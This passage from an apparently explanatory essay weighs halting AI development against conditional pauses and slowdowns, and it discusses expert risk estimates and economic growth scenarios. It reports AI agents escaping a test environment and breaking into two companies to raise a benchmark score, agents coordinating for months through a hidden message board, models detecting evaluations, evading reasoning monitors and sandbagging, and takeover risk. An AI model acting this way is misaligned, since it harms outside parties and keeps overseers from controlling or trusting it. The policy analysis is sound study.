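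The feedback loop is real, but nobody has shown whether r is above 1, which is what it would take for the loop to run away. A laboratory that doubles its speed and stays there will reach any threshold sooner, but the doubling doesn't create a threshold. In an explosion, the speed would keep rising. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment in much the same way, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could still appear.

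### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect no such threshold, even if AI methods keep improving quickly. They call AI a "normal" technology, a category that includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They think AI will change the world only as fast as people and organizations adopt it, which will take decades. Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. Factories gained little from it until their owners rebuilt them around production lines.

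Adoption is even slower where errors can kill people. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced more data for further improvement, but this took more than two decades because developers had to test each round carefully.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, apply this reasoning to loss of control. They distinguish capability, which belongs to the AI system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. They expect capability to keep growing but see no critical point at which humans become unable to stay in charge. An organization tries a system on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owner will shut it down and redesign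 it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely on resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover. They oppose policies that restrict powerful AI to a few developers, because such policies would make everyone dependent on the same few models. A flaw in one of those models could cause damage everywhere, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restrictions could also deprive defenders of useful tools and keep outside researchers from studying safety. Unlike these restrictions, a halt would also bind the leading companies, but it would need similar enforcement, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to become more draconian as the cost of building capable AI falls.

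*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that doesn't make it continuous with earlier technologies. It accepts that they may be right about policy, though for different reasons.

Another difficulty is that slow adoption outside AI companies doesn't slow AI research, because those companies can use their own systems as soon as the systems work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unlimited self-improvement is possible and could have sudden effects, and they want early warning systems for it. Their point about trust also assumes that a system's behaviour on small tasks predicts its behaviour on large ones, which would not hold for a deceptive AI. They regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it.

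If they are right, a general halt would give up large benefits to avoid a cliff that isn't there. But they don't claim to have ruled the cliff out. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI's goals differ disastrously from its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could help settle whether it is. That is compatible with the first premise of the bus argument, which is only that a threshold may exist. They disagree more strongly with the advice to stop before finding out.

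### A slope with no edge

Catastrophe could also come without any jump in capability. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, these institutions have less reason to serve people. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has little incentive to represent its citizens.

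This can happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't. The economy might grow quickly throughout, which would hide the change. In the milder version, people stay rich but have less and less say. In the harsher one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues consider the loss of influence effectively irreversible and think it could end in extinction.

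Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that this story leaves out resistance. People interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, so a trend toward disempowerment might slow, reverse or end in open conflict. He adds that just expecting a technological threshold could cause a sudden social upheaval before anyone reaches it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but doubt that it would last. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politics and culture, and a country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't.

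On a slope, caution still makes sense, but there is no single moment when stopping is critical. Suppose the benefit of development equals the level reached, x, and the harm from lost influence is x²/100. The net benefit peaks at 25, when x = 50. Overshooting to 55 reduces it to 24.75, a loss of only 1%, whereas overshooting by the same amount at a cliff could lose everything.

As people gradually lose influence, they may also lose the ability to change course, until they can no longer stop even if they all want to. That point would be a threshold, and it might pass without any visible event. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of such tipping points among the open research questions. Part of the bus argument therefore applies to gradual change too, but with the threshold in human institutions instead of in the AI systems.

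Stopping development would not be enough, because companies could keep replacing workers with the AI they already have. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that managing this risk depends in large part on how society adopts AI and on making sure that people can still meet their basic needs.

### Several thresholds, each with its own remedy

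A single cliff may also be too simple a picture, because AI can become dangerous in several ways at different levels of capability. It might help someone make a biological weapon before it can run a company on its own, or break into computer networks before it can do either. In 2026, the policy researcher Helen Toner recommended that people who predict a sudden change name the milestone they think will cause it, such as fully automated AI research, instead of using the vague term "artificial general intelligence".

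If different AI risks have different thresholds, each risk can have its own defences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that a would-be bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. They also say that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that these tools, which anyone could download, became a standard part of computer defence. For AI agents that act on their own, *AI as Normal Technology* suggests giving each system access only to what it needs, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs.

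The early internet shows that defences can take time to catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan recall when fifteen-year-olds could bring down large shopping sites. They also concede that their argument about slow adoption doesn't cover attackers, who can use a new capability without waiting for any organization to adopt it.

If this picture is right, it supports targeted limits, such as withholding one dangerous ability until a defence is ready, while the rest of AI development continues. These limits work best when the thresholds are far apart. But general-purpose models tend to gain many abilities together, and automated research would bring all the thresholds closer at once. Governments would have to prepare several defences in a hurry, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". A single threshold could also be a cliff if an engineered disease were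 deadly enough.

### How likely do experts think extinction is?

Some researchers have estimated the danger, and their numbers differ widely. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky put a journalist's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5%. Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave the estimate of about 50% mentioned earlier. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the danger at more than 10% within a decade. He was speaking in support of Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, was asked on British television about Hubinger's figure.

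| Who | Date | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | reported December 2025 | 99.5% that AI kills a particular journalist |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | more than 10% that AI wipes out humanity within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" |
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | about 50% that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI |

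These estimates aren't directly comparable, because Hubinger's covers ten years and Irving's has no deadline. They also come from people alarmed enough to speak publicly, so they don't show what a typical expert believes. And they are estimates of the chance of extinction, not the chance that a threshold exists. Someone certain of the cliff could give a low figure because they expect people to stop in time, while someone who expects the slope could still give a high one.

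The science writer Philip Ball objects to the whole discussion in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026). He thinks the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on the public, drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines, and that journalists defer to AI developers when they should question them. He wants people to challenge the framing instead of arguing about percentages. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) similarly argues that talk of a future catastrophe makes AI executives seem indispensable and draws attention away from present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers.

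Both give good reasons not to treat an insider's percentage as a measurement. But companies' motives for telling a story don't determine whether it is true, and the arguments about feedback and irreversibility would be just as strong or weak coming from someone outside the industry.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different objection to the numbers, which they regard as personal judgments with no solid basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but there is no comparable record or precise model for human extinction from AI. They favor policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is right.

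Irving also offers his 50% as a rough figure, to express that several fundamental disputes about AI are unresolved. He expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, which he considers a reason to pause now. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same uncertainty as a reason to avoid drastic restrictions and collect better evidence.

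## Would warning signs come in time to stop?

The main alternative to stopping now is to continue and stop when signs of danger appear. People who favour it can accept that there may be a cliff and that nobody knows where it is, but they reject the bus argument's third premise, that warnings may not come in time. If they are right, people can go on enjoying the gains from AI until they have a specific reason to give them up.

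### How a conditional pause works

A driver's promise to brake "when I see the edge" means little unless everyone agrees beforehand on what the edge looks like. A workable conditional pause therefore has four parts:

1. A named capability, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help.
2. A capability evaluation, meaning a test of whether a system can do this. Evaluators might divide the job into separate tasks and count how many the system completes.
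3. A safety margin, so that the alarm goes off early. The rule might apply once a system can do 80% of the tasks with 80% reliability, for example, when it still can't do the whole job.
4. A duty to stop, which lasts until the developer has good evidence that the danger won't arise.

Supporters of a pause triggered by warning signs think it would work better than pausing at once. Safety researchers would have more capable systems to study when the pause came. The pause might also last longer, because a government that has seen an alarming test result has more reason to keep it in place than one acting on a theory. The policy is also less demanding. Most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous AI system, and no company has to give up anything it is already doing.

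They admit that a flat ban is easier to explain and harder to game. They also recognize that the tests might miss the moment when a system becomes dangerous, so they propose setting the bar low. If a clumsy attempt at deception is enough to trigger the pause, developers should still be some way from a system that deceives people well.

Critics reply that supporters of a conditional pause have already agreed to stop and are only arguing about when, and that stopping later requires more things to go right. The tests have to look for the right capability and detect it, the people in charge have to take the result seriously, companies have to obey, and nobody can leak or steal the dangerous system in the meantime. If each of these five conditions independently has an 85% chance of being met, there is a 44% chance that all of them are. An immediate pause needs only the last two, which gives it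 a 72% chance.

That comparison assumes that governments have adopted the policy. If they had a 10% chance of adopting an immediate pause and a 50% chance of adopting a conditional one, the overall chances of success would be 7% and 22%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a policy that depends on more conditions can still be more likely to succeed. Testing might also improve the odds over time. Evaluators learn from each round how capability relates to danger, and a system that fails a laboratory test can alarm a sceptical lawmaker without hurting anyone.

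### Three conditions for braking late

Stopping at the last safe moment requires the driver to know where the edge is, brake before reaching it, and make sure the brakes still work by then.

For a conditional pause, knowing where the cliff edge is means knowing which capabilities to test for. Companies test whether their systems could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks because people can easily imagine those disasters. But someone playing a far better chess player can be sure of losing without knowing how, and a system much more capable than its makers might likewise do harm in a way nobody had thought to test for. Steady trends in test scores are only limited reassurance, since the tests may not measure the abilities that matter, and the trends could break if researchers found a much better way for AI systems to learn.

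The stopping lag matters for the second condition. Before any worldwide stop, the US government would have to decide that it wanted one and agree on terms with China. Arms control talks can take years even between two countries. A national law would be quicker, but it might still take months to come into force, and companies could challenge it in court.

Suppose that capability, measured on some scale, doubles every six months and that stopping development takes eighteen months. Capability then doubles three times before development ends, so the final AI systems are eight times as capable as the one that prompted the decision to stop. The warning therefore has to come at no more than one eighth of the capability level where the danger begins. In general, it has to come at or below the danger threshold divided by 2^(lag ÷ doubling time), where the lag is the time it takes to stop.

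| Doubling time | Stopping lag | Doublings after the decision | Highest safe trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1 | 1/2 of the threshold |
| 6 months | 18 months | 3 | 1/8 |
| 6 months | 36 months | 6 | 1/64 |
| 3 months | 18 months | 6 | 1/64 |

A trigger that was safe when governments chose it can become unsafe if progress speeds up. If the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic applied to the example, capability would double about every three months and grow about fiftyfold, instead of eightfold, during a stop that took eighteen months to carry out. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives a reason to treat METR's figure with care: Anthropic commissioned the assessment, and METR published it shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Whatever the exact figure, anyone who sets a trigger has to guess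 how fast AI will be improving when it is reached.

A decision to stop today would face the same lag. If the edge is less than three doublings away and stopping takes eighteen months, that decision would also come too late. Shortening the lag is therefore valuable whichever policy people prefer. Governments could negotiate an agreement, set up inspections and pass the necessary laws now, and leave only the order to stop for later.

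More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have called for preparations of this kind. Their July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, published soon afterwards by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, argues that the US government could already make American companies slow down with little setup time. If so, most of the lag would come from the international effort.

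The third condition is that the brakes keep working. They could fail if growing dependence on AI makes stopping harder or if a company's resolve weakens. Executives who say today that they would stop a dangerous project might later find it hard to do so under pressure from investors, customers and rivals.

### What happened when companies reached their own thresholds

AI companies have already tried a form of self-imposed conditional pause. Their safety policies name dangerous capabilities and promise stronger protections for any model that has them. In May 2025, Anthropic raised the protections on its newest model because it could not rule out that the model had a dangerous biological capability. Acting before there is proof is how a safety margin should work, but Anthropic went on developing more capable models.

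OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. The company won't release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal group recommends what to do, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

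A model reaches "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, including the most severe, in many well-protected real systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply this policy to a model called Astra, just after a serious accident with other models.

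| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 21 | OpenAI reveals that its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked other companies |
| Following weeks | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra |
| August 18 | OpenAI describes the two-week pause and says its largest planned training run is still on hold |
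| August 28 | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| September 1 | OpenAI concludes that Astra does meet the "Critical" threshold, and that its safeguards are good enough for release |

The policy appeared to work. Astra's test results came in over a few days, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared the day after the company concluded that it could not rule out the higher level. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security rules. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that automated monitors now checked for dangerous behaviour, and that staff should pause the activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. *OpenAI says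 it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

But the two-week pause followed the accident, not Astra's test results. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. According to Forlini, OpenAI staff later said the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board the company didn't know about. The warning came early enough to prevent a catastrophe, but people had missed months of earlier signs.

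The accident seems to have moved Sam Altman partly away from the release-and-learn approach that Lex Fridman attributed to him in 2023. Axios reported that, after the break-in, Altman said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

Astra also shows how little margin a threshold can leave. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to "meets the threshold" in 25 days, and the model already existed on the first day. OpenAI found the dangerous capability only after building it, and then strengthened the controls around it. That can be enough for a hacking tool that people can contain, but with a capability nobody could contain, the same sequence would have taken the bus over the edge. OpenAI's containment of other models had failed only weeks earlier.

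OpenAI also set the new security requirements itself, judged that it had met them, and restarted the large run. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the company's reasons and acknowledges that OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments. OpenAI may have judged well, but a public explanation is a weaker safeguard than a rule that lets someone outside the company block a restart.

The question of who decides became more pressing during those same weeks. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling The Next Web that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety. According to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed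 catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk.

This arrangement could improve the assessments, because the people judging a model would sit near the engineers who know it best. But those people could also find it harder to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if their colleagues are trying to release it. A conditional pause depends on that declaration, which under either arrangement comes from employees of the company that would have to stop.

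### What tests can and cannot detect

A test can prove that a system is able to do something, but not that it is unable to, because the evaluators may have asked in the wrong way or given the system poor tools. Bilge (2026) makes this point in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

Under the fourth part of a conditional pause, developers may resume only with good evidence that the danger won't arise. If tests can't show that a capability is missing, the pause might never end. OpenAI got around this by accepting that Astra had the capability and arguing that its safeguards were sufficient. A developer can test safeguards more directly, but this argument depends on the safeguards holding against a system that is good at breaking them.

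Tests also become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score gives only a minimum for the model's ability. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While taking the new test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

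All these tests measure a system that already exists. To stop short of a dangerous capability, developers would have to predict what the next system will be able to do. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High" for cybersecurity, and it warned about Astra only after it had Astra's results. Forlini reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters to expect powerful new models to "do quite unprecedented things in the real world". This forecast is reasonable but too vague for developers to use in deciding when to stop.

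Bilge also points out that AI systems can increasingly detect tests and may behave differently during them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report it published with the model in November 2026, recorded more signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of new models would behave dangerously, and that a test catches 90% of those and never fails a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognize the test half the time and behave well whenever they do, that chance rises to almost 6%. The test is still useful, but people who ignore this effect will underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about five.

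In September, OpenAI described decoy tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra may behave better, as OpenAI believes, but a model that recognized the decoys, or one whose harmful behaviour appears only after a delay, would get the same score.

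Tests of ability are less vulnerable than tests of behaviour, although a model could deliberately do badly on them. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by using automated auditors to check whether the company had trained it to underperform.

Finally, evaluators can't test an AI agent without running it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time, and Bilge notes that many others were still in training. A rule that restricts only the release of dangerous models would have applied too late to stop either group.

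### Driving no faster than one can see

The driver could also slow down instead of stopping or driving on at the same speed. A slower bus travels less far after the driver brakes. Drivers in fog learn to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see.

To return to the earlier example, suppose that stopping takes eighteen months and that tests can warn of a danger two doublings ahead. Capability should then double no more than once every nine months. If it currently doubles every six, developers have to slow to two thirds of their present pace, or governments have to cut the stopping lag to a year. If tests give no advance warning, the rule becomes an argument for stopping, because no pace is slow enough.

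Anthropic moved from a conditional pause toward this middle course during 2026. In June, the company wanted AI laboratories to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors, according to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, no longer wanted to wait for that sign, and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should already be slowing capability growth so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

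Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation. He still considers a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers build, test and restrain their systems, and he disputes that AI development is a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't specify a test for deciding that.

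His proposed law would require companies near the frontier to assess risks whenever they start training a model or using it internally. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, government testers or licensed outsiders could also block releases and internal training, and evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. The law would also stop models from going further if they crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety. Together, these provisions amount to a conditional pause with an outside referee, which OpenAI's policy lacked in August.

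The law would also set a speed limit on the feedback loop in AI research. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

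A waiting period mainly gives people time to learn about a model before it helps build another. Fourteen days looks too short for that. OpenAI needed 25 days to settle whether Astra met its threshold, so a 14-day wait that began with the first alarm would have ended before OpenAI had an answer. A 60-day wait would have been long enough, but even 90 days might not have exposed the agents that left each other notes for months.

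Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the whole approach inadequate. In response to Amodei's September essay, he imagined a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to about 50. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) decided in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50. He thinks the driver has to stop the car.

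His revised figure is about right if each generation of models takes six months and nothing improves during the wait. Adding 14 days would then reduce 90 km/h to about 84, and adding 60 to 90 days would reduce it to between 60 and 68. Häggström also calculated that if six more generations lead to a system that nobody can stop, the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. The longer waits would add up to between 12 and 18 months. These are upper limits, because staff could go on making progress with older models.

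Amodei's plan therefore suits someone who thinks developers can learn to see the danger coming and need rules, referees and a little more time, but it doesn't address the version of the bus argument in which the edge could be just ahead. In that case, the next, more capable model might be fatal, and waiting two or three months before using it to develop its successor doesn't prevent anyone from building that model in the first place.

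The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this scenario, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040.

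The two countries agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and they ban runaway intelligence explosions. Companies in several countries then develop AI in the open. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios in *First look* that they should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. Even with this slowdown, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

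Plan A satisfies the argument that nobody should drive faster than they can see, provided researchers use the extra decade to see further ahead. Its ban on intelligence explosions also puts a barrier where many people expect the edge to be. But the bus keeps moving toward superintelligence, so the plan would not satisfy someone who thinks superintelligence itself is the cliff.

Because such an agreement might take a long time, the group also proposed four ways for the US to slow its own companies:

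- A temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- Fixed shares of computing power. Companies might have to spend at least 70% on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which would leave little for building more capable systems.
- A ban on using recent models for AI research. Companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.
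- A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company.

The nine-month rule resembles Amodei's waiting period but is three to four and a half times as long. It would have little effect while progress was slow and a large effect if AI began to speed up its own development, so people who doubt that this will happen should find it easy to accept. The fixed shares, by contrast, would gain most of their time early on, at lower levels of capability, when the authors think extra time is worth less.

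The authors think the fourth option is best if governments can carry it out well, because it limits the danger itself instead of the speed and forces governments to state how much danger they would accept. In their example, AI goes from fully automating programming to outperforming top experts at almost everything in a year and a half. They suppose that at full speed this carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The rule might let the US reduce that to about 40% while staying ahead of China, which works out to a limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. The authors call this limit "enormously high" and contrast it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They would tighten it if China adopted similar rules.

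## What would be given up by stopping?

Stopping AI development early would mean giving up any benefits it could have brought before reaching the danger threshold. The fourth premise of the bus argument is that these benefits don't outweigh the risk. Judging that premise requires some idea of how large the benefits are, and economists' estimates differ enormously.

### The case against stopping

An economy that grows 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, while one that grows 10% a year doubles in about seven. If more capable AI would raise growth that much, each year of a halt would leave people further behind where they would otherwise have been. Their health and education would suffer too, because richer countries can spend more on hospitals, schools and clean water. Dario Amodei, who began his career as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases, writes that he moved into AI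 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up that work.

Many supporters of a pause say they welcome technology in general and make a single exception for AI. Their opponents reply that if AI can do most of the work people do, including research, it will soon be behind most inventions and improvements in living standards, so halting it would be much like halting technology itself. They compare a halt to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have delayed most of the technologies that came later.

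Economic history gives this comparison some support. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, asked what would have happened if American businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, while the machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. They estimated that this would have eliminated 87% of the growth up to 2023 in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and equipment doesn't explain. A halt to AI development would differ from this freeze because companies could still automate new tasks with existing AI, ordinary software and other machines. The estimate is also rough, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to work out which tasks businesses had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

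Some opponents of a pause also deny that AI's dangers are new. The spread of farming wiped out whole hunter-gatherer cultures, often violently, and for their members that was the end of the world. These opponents argue that people today may also lose the world they know in exchange for progress, and that the AI systems that come afterwards will matter too. Someone who values future AI lives as highly as human ones will consider human extinction a smaller loss than most people would. But the hunter-gatherers who died didn't share in the later prosperity. Their history shows that progress can come with catastrophes, but it doesn't show that the victims should have accepted that exchange.

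### How fast could the economy grow?

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electricity, antibiotics and computers did not permanently change that rate. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts two economists' views of what AI will do. Daron Acemoglu expects it to raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, while Anton Korinek has published scenarios in which the economy grows by 18% a year.

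Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, suggests that sustained economic growth of 10 to 20% a year may be possible, because AI would speed up research, medicine, manufacturing and finance at the same time. In a February 2026 interview with the New York Times, he put the figure at 10 to 15%. He runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in high expectations, though his essay also warns that many workers could lose their jobs.

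Economists at his company, Anthropic, have worked out what such figures would require. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) treats the American economy as a collection of tasks and varies how many of them AI affects, how much it helps and how often it replaces the worker. The table gives the results for 2030.

| Scenario | Tasks AI affects | Growth that year | GDP compared with no AI | Workers' share of income | Unemployment |
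| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | none | 2.0% | same | 60.0% | 3.8% |
| Modest | 4% | 2.4% | 1.6% higher | 59.4% | 3.9% |
| Substantial | 12% | 5.4% | 8.3% higher | 56.1% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 30% | 15.4% | 32.4% higher | 45.2% | 11.9% |

These are scenarios, not forecasts, and the economists give no probabilities for them. The 15.4% is growth in a single year, and the model doesn't show that it could last. The scenarios also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which would raise growth, and catastrophes, which would lower it.

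According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Many people expect that same feedback loop to lead to the cliff. If they are right, pursuing the largest gains also means facing the greatest danger.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They don't doubt the technology, and they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they argue that double-digit growth would need five things to be true at once:

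1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of moving their money to things that need human contact or scarce materials.
3. Customers can buy the extra output, and firms invest in producing it.
4. Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

They recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Being twice as rich implies growth of 4.7% a year, and being ten times as rich implies 16.6%. Moll and Imas have bet money that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

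Their baseline is still more than double the historical rate, so even sceptics of an economic explosion can think a halt would be expensive. Others expect far faster growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of useful tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

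### Weak links

Much of this disagreement is about how much the tasks that AI can't do will hold back everything else. Suppose a new drug takes five years to design and seven to test on patients. An AI that designed drugs instantly would cut the total from twelve years to seven. Further improvements in its designs wouldn't shorten that, because testing, the weak link, would still take seven years.

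In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) applies this idea to the economy. His desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but he isn't 100 million times as productive. The computer can do calculations almost instantly, but he still has to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test.

Let s be the share of GDP that people spend on a group of tasks, and let σ (sigma) measure how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If machines could do those tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed, Jones and Tonetti show that GDP would be multiplied by

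(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, this is 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would make the economy only about 2% larger. Unlimited amounts of all the cognitive work that AI might take over, which they put at a third of GDP, would make it 50% larger. Jones and Tonetti think σ is nearer 0.3, which reduces that gain to about 19%. If σ were 0.75, the economy would more than triple, and if it were 1, the gain would have no limit, because people could replace any scarce task with an abundant one. The gains forgone by stopping therefore depend heavily on σ, which economists have trouble measuring.

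The formula gives a single jump in the size of the economy. To study growth over time, Jones and Tonetti simulated an economy in which automation also helps people find new ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor thinks Jones's assumptions make automation arrive too late.

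Jones published his essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in the summer of 2026. According to a note on the author, Anthropic approached him about a job after the paper was in proofs, and he became a paid employee on June 30 while on leave from Stanford. He had finished the argument before he had a financial stake in it. He is also one of the economists behind Anthropic's scenarios.

Because of weak links, a short pause seems to give up less, since AI produces its largest gains only after it has automated nearly everything. Jones points out that an attacker can do great damage by breaking just one link, such as the financial system. Society could therefore face serious risks from AI well before it received most of the benefits.

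A halt would leave us with today's AI but nothing stronger. How much we would give up depends on whether today's AI is more like electricity in 1880, when most of the benefits were still to come, or electricity now. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle notes that generating electricity makes up only about 2% of the British economy. Electricity became so cheap that people hardly think about it, and growth now comes from other things. More of it might add little today, although losing it would be a disaster.

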